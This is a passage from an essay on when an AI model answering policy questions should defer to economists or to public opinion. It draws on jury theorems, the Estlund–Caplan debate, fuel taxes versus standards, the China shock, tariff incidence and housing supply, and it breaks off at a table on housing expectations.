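*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the experiment, cites a "growing consensus" that developers should not be the only ones deciding how models behave. The companies have since consulted more people, but they still make the decisions themselves. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide who largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of it where they disagreed. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, but this was more about their hopes than about a model's rules. Anthropic employees still helped write the current constitution, as one of them, Joe Carlsmith, mentions in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*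 (2026). Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes further and calls for a citizens' assembly on AI that is independent of both the companies and national governments.

### When a majority is good evidence

Ordinary people know things that economists can miss. A furniture worker knows whether the colleagues laid off with her found new jobs, and at what pay. A tenant in a rent-controlled building knows whether the landlord still does repairs, and a small builder knows how long a permit takes in practice. Economists can study all of this, but only once someone has noticed it and collected the data. Voters' doubts that the government would return the revenue from a carbon tax may have been knowledge of this kind.

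Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, count this pooling of scattered knowledge among the reasons democracies can make good decisions. They add that political conflict brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden. But an opinion poll collects this information poorly. Most people who answer a question about Buy American rules have never worked in a factory that depends on them, and their guesses count as much as a machinist's experience. The machinist, in turn, knows whether her plant got more federal orders, but not whether higher costs destroyed jobs somewhere else.

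There is also a mathematical argument for trusting majorities, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 51% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 73% of the time. With 10,000 people, that rises to about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why the two conditions, competence and independence, rarely both hold.

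If each person has a 49% chance of being right, the same arithmetic makes a majority of 10,000 wrong about 98% of the time. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) argues that people could "easily" do worse than a coin, because they have more or less systematic views and someone with a bad system can be wrong every time. Caplan's four biases would be systematic errors of this sort. If he is right about them, the size of the majority for Buy American rules is no evidence in their favour.

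Voters' opinions often aren't independent even when they never speak to each other, because they have seen the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Adding jurors doesn't help, since they all watch the same footage. A closed factory could have a similar effect on opinions about trade. Millions of people see it on the news, while the benefits of cheaper imports are spread thinly over everyone's shopping and don't make the news. Dietrich and Spiekermann still expect larger groups to be more reliable than smaller ones if people are competent on most questions, but they reject the idea that a huge group becomes infallible.

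People may also be following a leader. If each person would be right with probability *p* when judging alone, a very large crowd remains reliable only if the chance that each of them copies the leader is below:

1 − 1 ÷ (2*p*)

If people who judge for themselves are right 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong once more than about 17% of people follow a mistaken leader instead. The wide gap between Republicans and Democrats on broad tariffs suggests that many voters take their view from their party, although some may have chosen the party for its view. A popular chatbot could become a leader too. If enough people learned their economics from it, its makers would learn little from polling them.

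One reason for optimism, according to Dietrich and Spiekermann, is that people who discover they are usually wrong can reverse their judgements. But voters have little chance to discover this about trade policy, because they almost never learn what would have happened under a different one.

A majority's judgement is therefore good evidence when people can see the answer for themselves, from different positions, and notice when they are mistaken. The question "Have rents gone up around here?" meets these conditions fairly well, but "Would rent control make housing easier to find in ten years?" doesn't, because nobody has seen the answer and most people have heard the same few arguments. The majority's judgement is also weaker evidence if people's answers depend on the wording, as they did when Nordhaus and Rivers asked about the minimum wage. A deliberative poll, which records opinions after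 people have studied and discussed a question, would be better evidence than an ordinary one.

Popularity doesn't make a causal claim true, and on most disputed questions in economics that is reason enough not to give weight to public opinion. But a popular belief can be a reason to check the evidence again. If most people think a policy helped their town and economists think it didn't, a model should check whether the economists measured what happened to the town. If they did and still found no benefit, the belief's popularity is not further evidence that the policy helped.

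### Being right and being in charge

Voters can be wrong about what a tariff does and still be entitled to decide whether to have one. Estlund defended this view in Cato Unbound (2006), in reply to Caplan, who had suggested giving more political power to people who understand economics. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what the government should do, but he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He gives the name "expert/boss fallacy" to the mistake of concluding that people should rule because they know better.

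Estlund argues that expertise justifies power only if we also assume that whoever knows best may force everyone else to obey. Most people would reject that premise in other cases. It would mean that, if Catholic doctrine were true, Catholics would have the right to rule over everyone who doubted it. Estlund proposes instead that a claim to expertise justifies power only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept it. He excludes crazy or vicious views, but not merely mistaken ones. He doubts that any division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would pass this test. Even though Caplan adjusted for income, race and gender, a reasonable person could still suspect economists of a bias that nobody has thought to measure.

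Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy is right. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections to rule by the knowledgeable would also defeat democracy. Estlund had already granted in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a majority also gives orders and needs a justification for doing so.

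Estlund finds that justification by comparing democracy to a jury trial. A jailer has to hold a prisoner whom a jury has convicted, even if the jury was wrong, because trials tend to find the truth and people with very different views can accept them. A coin flip would treat everyone equally too, but nobody would think it gave the jailer the right to lock someone up. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance, although it doesn't have to be the most accurate method. Whether Estlund's argument is circular depends on which views count as reasonable, and he mostly leaves that undefined.

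Estlund's theory limits who may decide, but it doesn't settle what is true. A jailer bound by a verdict must keep the prisoner but needn't believe he is guilty. Estlund says that a democratic result gives people a moral reason to obey the law but no great reason to change their minds, and that they may form their opinions from whatever sources they think best. A model can therefore say that Congress had every right to pass the Buy American rules and that each job they created was expensive. On Estlund's view, the model would even be wrong to hide the cost out of respect for voters, since their authority depends partly on their making better decisions than chance would produce.

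Estlund's question is a better argument for public input into the rules that AI companies write for their models than for answers that agree with the public. A chatbot that estimates the cost of a job isn't anyone's boss, but a company that writes the rules for a model with hundreds of millions of users is closer to being one, because it influences what they all read without giving them a vote.

### What models can do for voters

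In September 2026, the economist Lionel Page argued that models will give laypeople more power over experts, whereas Williams expects them to strengthen experts' influence. Page compares an expert to a firm whose customers can't easily judge its products. The firm can charge more than its products are worth, and an expert whose audience can't check his claims can likewise win more attention and status than he deserves. Page calls this "intellectual market power" and argues that models reduce it by making claims easy to check. His example is Didier Raoult's claims about hydroxychloroquine. One of the studies behind them reported on 80 patients and had no control group. Few viewers could have found that out and understood why it mattered, but anyone can now ask a model about it.

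The Raoult example is easy because he was a single confident scientist and the evidence was against him. A model would find it harder to help a laid-off worker question what nearly all economists say about NAFTA. A useful answer would explain that the economists were judging the average effect on Americans, and that Americans can gain on average while some towns lose badly, so her experience is consistent with their claim. She would then know what the experts had and hadn't said. But she would be relying on the model to describe their research fairly, so some of the economists' market power would have moved to the company that built the model. Page himself accepts that models can lean left on economic questions.

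Lazar and Manuali also think models could help citizens find information, understand official language and test dubious claims before they vote. They are much more sceptical about using models in the decision itself. Some researchers have had models predict how individuals would vote on new proposals, or write a statement that most of a group would support. Lazar and Manuali object that people who lose because of a model's output can't inspect how it reached the result, as they could by counting the ballots after a vote. Predicting votes from an earlier survey also takes away people's chance to change their minds by arguing with others, and better models wouldn't remove either problem.

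Their worry about summaries depends more on how good the models are. Governments receive thousands of comments on proposed rules. A model could summarise them, but the models of 2024 tended to overlook points that only a few people had made. Today's models are probably better at this, but an official using one to summarise comments on a tariff should still check that the summary includes the few from towns that expect to lose their main employer.

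## The case for separating findings from values

Voters can be entitled to choose a policy even when they are wrong about its effects. A model can respect that by reporting what specialists have found and how firmly, naming the values the choice depends on, and leaving the choice to the user. Under this approach, economists have authority only over the questions they study. Their vote that a carbon tax is cheaper than car standards is evidence about cost, but a country might reasonably care about other things too.

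### A fuel tax or fuel-economy standards?

Suppose a user asks whether her country should cut emissions from cars by taxing fuel or by setting fuel-economy standards, which require each carmaker's new vehicles to reach a minimum average efficiency. The economists' main claim is that the tax costs less, and more than nine in ten panel members agreed when they voted on a carbon tax. Davis and Knittel (2017), in *Are Fuel Economy Standards Regressive?*, cite estimates that standards are three to six times more costly than a carbon tax. That conclusion depends on several causal claims:

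- Dearer fuel makes people drive less as well as buy more efficient cars. The Niskanen Center illustrates this with an estimate that a 10% rise in the price of fuel cuts its use by 3%.
- Standards make each mile cheaper, so people drive more, which cancels some of the saving.
- Standards give people a reason to keep old, inefficient cars for longer.
- American standards set looser targets for larger vehicles, so they don't encourage anyone to buy a smaller one.

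The Mini Cooper shows how odd the last effect can be. In 2012 it was one of the smallest cars on American roads, but it emitted 296 grams of carbon dioxide per mile against a target of 244. A carmaker that misses its overall target has to buy permits, at about $40 a ton. If a Mini covers 200,000 miles in its lifetime, it exceeds its target by 10.4 tons, which works like a hidden tax of about $400. Some much larger vehicles met their easier targets and got a hidden subsidy.

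Economists are more confident in the principle than in any particular tax. On the Clark Center's page, Robert Hall of Stanford called the claim "totally basic economics!", but his colleague Jonathan Levin commented that in practice a huge amount would depend on the design. The panel was also judging a tax on carbon in all fuels, which can bring cheap emissions cuts in power stations and factories. A tax on petrol and diesel alone can't do that, although Davis and Knittel consider it the cheapest way to cut emissions from driving.

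Who pays for a policy is a separate question from how much it costs the country. Economists leave the tax itself out of the country's cost because the government can give the money back, so a fuel tax can cost the country less than standards would and still cost a particular driver more.

Davis and Knittel compared the cars people own in richer and poorer neighbourhoods. Counting only new cars, they found that fuel economy standards took a slightly larger share of income from richer households, mainly because those households buy more new cars. When they included used cars, standards took a larger share from poorer households. A carbon tax is harder on poorer households than standards are if the government keeps the revenue, but easier on them if it returns the revenue in equal payments to everyone. These results are approximate because Davis and Knittel assumed that buyers bear the whole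 cost of standards, which they couldn't verify, and that standards don't change which car anyone buys, which they say is incorrect.

No study can settle how much a long-distance commuter should lose so that the country saves money, how much people today should give up to limit climate change, or whether to accept a less efficient policy because voters will tolerate more of it. In *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*, Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026) asked 1,817 Americans about emissions from power plants. On average, respondents wanted a 13% cut under standards but only 1% to 2% under a tax on consumers. By the researchers' estimate, a majority would accept a cut of about 15% under standards and 5% under the tax. If drivers feel the same way about cars, standards might cut emissions more than a tax would, even though they are the more expensive policy.

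The table gives a short answer to the user's question under each of the four policies.

| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Follow the experts | Use a fuel tax. Nearly all leading economists think taxing carbon is cheaper than setting standards for cars, because it rewards people for driving less as well as for buying efficient cars. |
| Stay neutral | People disagree about this. Supporters of a tax say it is cheaper and leaves drivers more choice. Supporters of standards say they save fuel without raising its price. It depends on how you weigh cost, fairness and convenience. |
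| Give weight to the public | Standards are probably the better choice. Fewer than one in four Americans think a fuel tax is the cheaper option, and a policy that voters reject won't cut emissions for long. |
| Separate findings from values | A tax cuts emissions at a lower total cost, and about nine in ten economists on a leading panel agree. It is harder on poorer households than standards are, unless the government returns the money in equal payments. If total cost matters most to you and you trust the government to pay the rebate, that favours the tax. If you doubt the rebate, or mainly want to protect people who have to drive a lot, that favours standards. |

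The first answer goes further than the economists did, because they voted on which policy was cheaper, not on which one a country should adopt. The neutral answer omits the strong support for the claim about cost. A company's neutrality rules could allow either the neutral answer or the last one. The last answer is the longest and leaves the user with the most work, which some people who ask a chatbot for advice won't want, but it tells them what would change the recommendation.

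### When "better off" leaves someone worse off

The last answer assumes that a model can report findings without slipping values into them. That is harder than it looks, because some of economists' ordinary words contain a value judgement. For example, under a common test called the Kaldor–Hicks test, a policy makes a country better off if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never compensate them. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed versions of this test in 1939.

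A hypothetical country has three households and a fuel tax of 40 cents a gallon. Two of the households burn 500 gallons a year each, and the third burns 2,000 because it is far from work. The government collects $200 from each of the first two and $800 from the third, then returns $400 to each household. Lower emissions are also worth $50 to each household, after subtracting the value of the trips it no longer makes. The first two households each end up $250 ahead, and the third ends up $350 behind. Total gains exceed total losses by $150, so the country passes the test, and the average household is $50 better off.

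The first two households could pay the third $350 and still have $150 left between them, but nothing requires them to. Adding up the gains and losses also means counting every dollar equally. If a dollar lost by the third household counts one and a half times as much as a dollar gained by the others, the loss comes to $525, which is more than the $500 in gains, and the policy does more harm than good. Economists can measure the $350 loss without being able to measure how much it should count.

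The panel's statement that Americans were better off "on average" with NAFTA relies on the same kind of sum. In WAMC's *Real economists study fake candidate* (2013), Paola Sapienza suggested that this habit of averaging might explain why economists disagree with the public, but the evidence is only mixed. When Sapienza and Zingales asked people why they thought NAFTA had hurt the average citizen, 20% said they were personally worse off. But the gap between economists and the public wasn't reliably wider on statements explicitly about the average person.

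A model can avoid the problem by being more specific. It can say that total gains exceeded total losses and that nobody compensated the people who lost their jobs, instead of saying that "Americans were better off", which combines a finding with a view about whose losses matter.

### Choosing what to measure

Values also affect which outcomes researchers study. The World Economic Forum's *Is there a cost effective way to cut carbon?* (2015) describes a study that modelled strict fuel-economy standards and a carbon price. The standards cost 10% of world output in 2050, compared with 6% for the carbon price. But the standards cut passenger vehicles' fuel use by 47%, while the carbon price cut it by 6% and got most of its savings from power stations and industry.

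A government that mainly wants to import less oil might therefore prefer standards. Austan Goolsbee of the University of Chicago made a similar point when he voted on the panel's statement. He thought the tax was almost by definition better for cutting carbon, but not necessarily for other aims, such as national security. If a model reports only the cost per ton of carbon, its answer assumes that the user's aim is to cut carbon, even if every number is correct.

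### Do economists' politics affect their findings?

A more serious difficulty is that economists' findings may depend on their politics. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) looked for signs of this in academic writing. They inferred the politics of 2,471 economists from campaign donations or signed petitions, then trained an algorithm to predict those politics from the phrases in the economists' papers. Phrases such as "rent seeking" and "median voter" were associated with right-leaning economists, and "child care" and "minimum wage" with left-leaning ones. The algorithm also accounted for each paper's subject, since labour economists write about wages whatever their politics. Given one right-leaning and one left-leaning economist whose papers were not in its training data, it correctly identifies which is which about 72% of the time.

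The researchers then scored the authors of 237 published estimates that matter for policy, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment. Economists whose writing looked more right-wing tended to report numbers that favoured less government intervention. Jelveh and colleagues illustrate the size of the difference with a formula for the top rate of income tax:

top tax rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5 × *e*)

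Here *e* measures how strongly high earners' taxable income responds to tax. The average estimate, 0.31, implies a tax rate of 68%. The most right-wing authors in this literature estimate *e* to be about 0.24 higher than the most left-wing authors do, which lowers the rate from 77% to 60%.

The formula includes a value judgement. It gives the rate that raises the most revenue from top earners, which is the best rate only for someone who puts no weight on what those earners lose. A model that reported "the optimal top tax rate is 68%" would pass on that judgement along with an uncertain estimate.

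The link between economists' politics and their findings is fairly consistent but not very precise. It was positive in 93% of the 324 versions of the analysis that Jelveh and colleagues ran, but statistically significant in only 29%. It disappeared for estimates with no clear political implication, as expected if politics is the reason. When they used only economists whose politics they had observed directly, they had 46 estimates and no significant result. They don't claim to have shown that politics causes the findings, because economists may also change their politics to fit what they find. Predictions based only on the first half of each author's papers gave a similar result, which makes that explanation less likely.

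Experiments can test cause and effect more directly. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. The researchers explain in Evonomics that everyone judged the same 15 quotations, but the name attached to each one varied at random. Some participants saw a mainstream economist's name, others saw the name of someone outside the mainstream or less central to it, and others saw no name. Agreement fell when the researchers replaced or removed the mainstream name.

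This isn't necessarily bias, because a respected economist's name is some evidence that a claim is sound, and a short quotation can mean different things from different people. A sentence about the power of employers, for instance, suggests one theory if a Marxist wrote it and another if a Chicago economist did. Javdani and Chang tested whether participants were just using the name as evidence, and concluded that they weren't. Changing the name didn't affect how confident people were in their answers, and it influenced specialists in the subject about as much as everyone else, although specialists should need the hint least. The effect also differed substantially with participants' own politics. These results suggest bias, but economists with different politics could also honestly disagree about whose judgement to trust.

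### Agreement across party lines

If politics strongly affected economists' judgements, the panel should split into a left and a right. Gordon and Dahl first looked for groups of members who tended to vote alike, and found only three or four individuals who differed from the rest and from each other. They then took the questions most likely to divide economists and marked which answers reflected faith in markets and which reflected concern about market failure or inequality. Individual members did not consistently favour either kind of answer. If all members had shared the same leanings, chance would still have produced differences as large as those observed about 70% of the time. Two members who had worked in Washington for opposing parties were no more likely to disagree than any other pair.

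Jelveh and colleagues reanalyzed the same votes and found a link with politics. Members whose writing or political activity placed them further right gave conservative answers more often. The two results are compatible, because a panel can have a mild political lean and still agree on most questions. Gordon and Dahl looked for camps, or for any differences at all, among about 40 people, and tests that general can miss a slight lean. Jelveh and colleagues tested for one particular pattern.

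Bryan Caplan, whose case against voters relies on economists' agreement, accepts something similar in *Me on Economists' Ideological Divide*. He finds an amazing consensus when he compares economists with the public, but much less when he compares them only with each other. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists: Not* reports a survey in which economists who voted Democratic often gave quite different answers from those who voted Republican, and only 49.3% of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage. Those questions were about what the government should do, whereas many of the panel's statements are about what a policy would do. Politics plausibly matters more for the first kind of question, which is a reason to keep the two apart.

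### Labelling the assumptions

A model can't fully separate findings from values, but it can state the assumptions that remain. In the fuel-tax answer, it could explain that "cheaper" refers to the total cost per ton of carbon dioxide, that a dollar counts the same whoever loses it, and that standards may do better if the aim is to use less oil. Where estimates vary with their authors' politics, as they seem to for taxes on high earners, it could give the range instead of one number.

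The model still has to decide which assumptions to mention, and its choice could reflect its own apparent preferences, such as concern about unemployment and inequality. A useful rule would be to mention any assumption that would reverse the recommendation if the user rejected it. Someone who cares most about the household that uses 2,000 gallons of fuel a year could then reject the fuel tax without disputing economists' findings.

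## How sound is the economists' view of trade?

If a model can safely follow economists on any disputed subject, it should be trade. Stantcheva (2023) notes in *Understanding of Trade* that none of the panel members who voted on free trade in 2012 disagreed that it makes production more efficient, gives consumers better choices, and brings long-run gains much larger than any effects on employment. The claim about efficiency comes from a two-century-old theory. But economists have had to revise their view of how easily people who lose their jobs to imports find new ones, and the claim about employment depends partly on this.

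### Why a country gains and some of its workers don't

According to the theory of comparative advantage, a country gains by making more of the goods it gives up least to make and importing others, even if it is better than its trading partners at making everything. Suppose a worker in Home can make 6 machines or 12 shirts a month, and a worker in Abroad can make 1 machine or 8 shirts. Home's workers are better at both, but Home gives up only 2 shirts to make an extra machine, while Abroad gives up 8.

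| Step | Home: machines | Home: shirts | Abroad: machines | Abroad: shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home moves 10 workers from shirts to machines | +60 | −120 | | |
| Abroad moves 20 workers from machines to shirts | | | −20 | +160 |
| Home trades 35 machines for 140 shirts | −35 | +140 | +35 | −140 |
| Net change | +25 | +20 | +15 | +20 |

Both countries end up with more of both goods without anyone working longer. But Home's gains depend on ten shirt workers becoming machine workers. Before trade, 12 shirts were worth 6 machines in Home, and at the new price of 4 shirts per machine they are worth 3. A worker who moves to a machine factory can now buy twice as many shirts as before, but one who has to keep making shirts can buy only half as many machines, and she may earn nothing if the shirt factory closes.

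Stantcheva describes two standard theories of trade, and in both, some workers lose. In the first, workers can't easily change industries, so trade hurts those who compete with imports and helps those who make exports. In the second, workers can change industries easily, and trade hurts the kinds of worker that are relatively scarce at home, which in the United States usually means less-skilled workers.

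In 2018, the Clark Center asked its European panel whether trade with China made most Europeans better off and whether it made some workers worse off. On the first question, Costas Meghir of Yale commented that "the key is in the word most". On the second, Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides wrote that workers "are made better off if they move to new jobs".

### Has the gap narrowed?

In the 2012 comparison, 95% of economists but only 46% of the public thought NAFTA had made Americans better off on average. Economists' views have hardly changed since. The Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* (2025) reports that in 2018, 94% of the economists who voted, weighted by their confidence, agreed that global supply chains had probably made tariffs substantially more costly than they were 25 years earlier. At a conference in October 2025, economists still agreed that tariffs would damage the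 American economy and argued mainly about how much.

Economists are less sure about some narrower questions. The Clark Center's *Chad Syverson* page, which lists one member's votes beside the panel's, shows that in 2024 the median member expected a tripling of tariffs on Chinese steel and aluminium to raise prices and disagreed that the gains would outweigh the losses, but was uncertain whether the US steel industry would gain jobs. The median member also expected tariffs on Chinese electric cars to raise prices and was uncertain about their effect on jobs. In early 2025, most members of the Clark Center's European panel who gave an opinion doubted that matching other countries' trade barriers would substantially reduce the US trade deficit. Several explained that a deficit reflects how much a country saves and invests, which tariffs barely change.

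Public opinion has moved much more. Gallup asks Americans whether trade is mainly an opportunity for growth through exports or a threat from imports. The share choosing "opportunity" was 44% in 1992, 41% in 2008 and 70% in 2018, according to *Views On Trade Over Time* (2018). Gallup reports that it later fell to 61%, then rose by 20 points in 2025 and reached 82% in 2026.

These figures overstate agreement with economists, because the question links the benefits of trade to exports and the dangers to imports. In the example above, Home exports machines to get shirts, so its benefit from trade is the imports. Stanford Public Pulse's *Basic Attitudes Toward Free Trade* reports that Americans also favour limiting imports if that helps protect the economy.

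Public opinion later turned against tariffs. In the Wall Street Journal's 2024 comparison, 47% of voters and no economists approved of tariffs of up to 20%. Another poll that October found 58% in favour of raising import taxes. But Stanford Public Pulse's *Basic Attitudes Toward Tariffs*, a review of 39 survey questions, lists three polls from early 2026 in which 55% to 61% opposed or disapproved of tariffs. One of them, of registered voters, found 38% in support. If economists are still as opposed as they were in 2024, the gap between them and voters has shrunk from 47 points to about 38, though the two polls used different wording.

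The average also hides a new division between the parties. In 2020, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans saw trade as an opportunity, according to Gallup figures in Hot Air's *Poll* (2020). The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Trade War Keeps Cost-Conscious Americans on the Edge of Their Seats* reports that in 2025, 58% of Republicans but only 5% of Democrats wanted higher tariffs even if prices rose, and 56% of Republicans but only 7% of Democrats thought tariffs left American workers better off. Democrats now answer much as economists do, while Republicans may be further from economists than the public as a whole was in 2024.

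Some of the Democrats' shift is probably a reaction to Donald Trump. *Trump administration trade policies have changed minds* (Gresser, 2026) compares the 51% of Democrats who liked a proposed Pacific trade agreement in 2015 with the 81% who supported free trade agreements in July 2026. Gresser's think tank favours trade, and support for one agreement isn't directly comparable to support for agreements in general. Still, people who came to like trade because they dislike Trump's tariffs could change their minds again under another president.

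### Mistakes and reasonable worries

Stefanie Stantcheva, a Harvard economist, surveyed 1,771 US residents in 2019 and another 2,148 in late 2020 to find out how people reason about trade. Only 19% knew that Canada was the largest buyer of American exports, and about a third didn't seem to understand that a tariff on a product usually raises its price. Mistakes about who pays tariffs may matter more. In a February 2025 Hoover Institution poll, support for tariffs depended on who people thought was paying them.

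Economists would share many of the public's other beliefs about trade. In Stantcheva's survey, 79% said trade contributed to unemployment in some sectors and the decline of some industries. About 61% thought high earners had gained from trade, and only a third as many thought middle-class or low earners had. Yet 63% wanted freer trade, and 62% thought the right policies could compensate those who lose from it. People who thought compensation was possible were much more likely to support free trade, even if they also thought it did harm.

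That correlation could run the other way, since someone who already likes trade may find it easier to believe that the losers can be compensated. Stantcheva's experiments help to settle this. A video on how trade raises productivity increased support for free trade. Another video, on trade's winners and losers and how the government could help the losers, increased support for helping them but did not change support for trade. Prompting people to think about losing their own job to foreign competition reduced their support for trade, and prompting them to think about the goods they buy had no effect.

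A model should therefore correct someone who thinks foreign governments pay US tariffs, but it shouldn't treat a worry about local jobs as the same kind of mistake. Listing the benefits of trade may not persuade people. *Can Evidence Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy* describes experiments from 2018 to 2022 in which short statements about these benefits made Americans more protectionist. Stantcheva's video on productivity had the opposite effect, perhaps because it explained how trade produces these gains instead of just reporting them.

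### What economists got wrong about China

Three economists produced the best evidence against simply deferring to economists on trade. Chinese exports to the United States surged in the early 2000s, after the US made normal trading terms with China permanent and China joined the World Trade Organization. Most economists had expected displaced factory workers to find other jobs or move to places with more work, and standard trade models predicted only modest differences in income between regions.

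In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared local labour markets that faced more Chinese competition with those that faced less. The competition stopped growing around 2010, but in 2019 the more exposed areas still had fewer factory jobs, fewer people in work and lower income per person than they would otherwise have had. They estimate that Chinese competition cut the share of the population in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, 55% of the total fall.

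Other employers did not replace most of the lost factory jobs. Autor and colleagues estimate that about 86% of the net loss turned into a fall in the overall employment rate. Few people left the affected areas, and earnings fell furthest for low-wage workers. The differences in income between areas were much larger than standard models had predicted. Autor and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of areas probably ended up poorer in absolute terms, even on generous assumptions about the benefits of cheap Chinese goods.

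The method compares some areas with others, so it misses anything that helped or hurt all of them equally, such as cheaper materials for manufacturers everywhere. It gives strong evidence that exposed places fell behind, but weaker evidence about how many jobs the whole country lost. It doesn't test whether the national gains exceeded the losses.

Economists revised their views accordingly. In an earlier paper, *The China shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson wrote that China's rise had challenged much of the received wisdom about how labour markets adjust to trade. Pissarides's "if" turned out to matter a great deal. But economists did not give up comparative advantage or start supporting tariffs, as their unanimous vote in 2024 shows. These views are consistent, because a tariff in 2025 doesn't restore a furniture factory that closed in 2004.

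The panel's 2012 statement may still be right about the country as a whole. But a model would mislead someone in a furniture town if it repeated the statement without mentioning that "the long run" could outlast her career.

### Who paid the tariffs?

The tariffs of 2018–19 and 2025 gave economists a rare chance to check their predictions about trade. In 2019, 86% of the US panel expected the latest tariffs on Chinese goods to fall mainly on American households, as Fortune's *Trump Tariffs Will Hurt Lower Income Americans Above All* (2019) reported.

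The importer always pays the tariff to US customs, but the foreign seller can bear part of the cost by charging less. *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs*, an analysis from the New York Fed, gives the example of a 25% tariff on a $100 good. If the seller keeps the price at $100, the importer pays $125 and bears the whole tariff. If the seller cuts the price to $80, the tariff is $20 and the importer pays $100, the same as before the tariff.

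Most studies have found that foreign sellers cut their prices very little. *The Incidence of Tariffs* (Gopinath and Neiman, 2025) puts most of the burden on Americans in both episodes. *America's own goal* (Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for 2025 from more than 25 million shipments. When the US put high tariffs on Brazil and India, exporters there kept their prices and shipped less. The main exception is Freund's *Tariff Incidence and Market Power*, which estimates that foreign sellers absorbed nearly half of the 2025 tariffs. *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated* (Durante and York) compares her result with earlier ones, including a study of 2018–19 by Sharat Ganapati and Colin Hottman.

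| Estimate | Tariffs | Share US importers bore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gopinath and Neiman | 2018–19 | 80 |
| Ganapati and Hottman, cited by Durante and York | 2018–19 | 60 |
| Hinz and colleagues | 2025 | 96 |
| Gopinath and Neiman | 2025 | 94 |
| New York Fed, cited by PYMNTS | 2025 (November only) | 86 |
| Freund | 2025 | 53 |

Caroline Freund's figure is lower mainly because she gives more weight to larger trade flows. Suppose nine small suppliers each sell the US $1 million of goods and leave their prices unchanged, while a tenth sells $91 million and lowers its price enough to absorb half the tariff. Americans then bear 95% of the tariff in the average across suppliers, but only about 55% of the total tariff bill. Her weighting is suited to measuring who paid the total, although some of the apparent price cuts may be importers switching to cheaper, lower-quality goods.

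Her result also fits a standard exception to the case for free trade. A country that buys a lot can use a tariff to push down the prices foreigners charge. It gains if it saves more than it loses from reduced trade and other countries don't retaliate. Freund doesn't claim that the 2025 tariffs met those conditions.

The economists were therefore right that Americans would bear most of the cost, but it is harder to confirm that households bore it. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) finds that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices. More than a third of that effect was indirect, including higher prices for American-made goods. The Supreme Court has since struck down many of the tariffs, and the refunds go to importers, not shoppers.

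Economists also somewhat overestimated how much the 2025 tariffs would raise prices. One likely reason is that shipping delays and exemptions kept the rates importers paid at about half the announced rates.

### Did the jobs come back?

Tariffs protect some factories but raise costs for others. A tariff on steel, for example, hurts American firms that build things out of steel. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce of the Federal Reserve found that the industries most exposed to the 2018–19 tariffs lost jobs relative to others, because costlier materials and foreign retaliation outweighed the protection. The three economists who had studied Chinese competition, working with Anne Beck, found that the tariffs had no clear effect on employment in the places they protected, while retaliation led to job losses, mostly in farming.

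It is too early to be as confident about the 2025 tariffs. American manufacturers shed 100,000 jobs between January 2025 and March 2026, according to a news summary in AllMind's *If he'd stayed on the golf course*. That is evidence against a quick revival, but it doesn't show how many jobs there would have been without the tariffs.

### What a model can say firmly

On this evidence, a model can state the following without much hedging:

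- A country can gain from importing things it could make more efficiently itself.
- Competition from imports can leave particular workers and towns worse off for more than a decade.
- American buyers bore more than half the cost of the 2018–19 and 2025 tariffs.
- Nearly all leading economists think broad tariffs do the US economy more harm than good.

It should mark these questions as disputed or uncertain:

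- How much of the 2025 tariffs foreign sellers absorbed. Estimates run from 4% to nearly half.
- How many jobs Chinese imports cost the United States as a whole, after counting any they helped to create.
- Whether a tariff on one product, such as steel, adds jobs in the industry it protects.
- Whether protecting an industry for reasons of national security is worth the higher prices, which depends on military risks as well as economics.

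## Does building more housing lower rents and prices?

More than half of homeowners and over four in five renters in American cities and suburbs say they want local housing to cost less. Most economists would predict that prices or rents would fall if a region got many more homes, but only about a third of residents expect that to happen in their own region.

Economists claim that if a region gets more homes, its rents and prices will be lower than they would have been with fewer. Suppose the average rent is $2,000 a month and would reach $2,400 in five years without new building. If extra homes reduce that future rent by 10%, tenants will pay $2,160. That is $160 more than they pay now, but $240 less than they would have paid without the new homes. The Roosevelt Institute's *There Is No Housing Affordability Without Building More Housing* applies this reasoning to Houston, where poorer households'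 rents rose despite a lot of construction. Those rents would probably have risen faster if Houston had built as little as San Francisco.

The claim is also about building more homes rather than allowing more to be built. After Chicago allowed larger buildings in some areas, land prices rose, but the number of new homes with permits did not change detectably over five years.

### What people expect

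The survey figures come from *The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025) and its online appendix. In three surveys between March 2022 and May 2023, the researchers asked people to imagine that their region's housing stock grew by an extra 10% over five years, so that a region expecting 1 million homes would have 1.1 million. People predicted how the prices and rents of existing homes would change, and answered similar questions about other markets. Each range below covers the surveys that included that question.

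| Change | Standard economic prediction | People who agreed (%) | People who predicted the opposite (%) |
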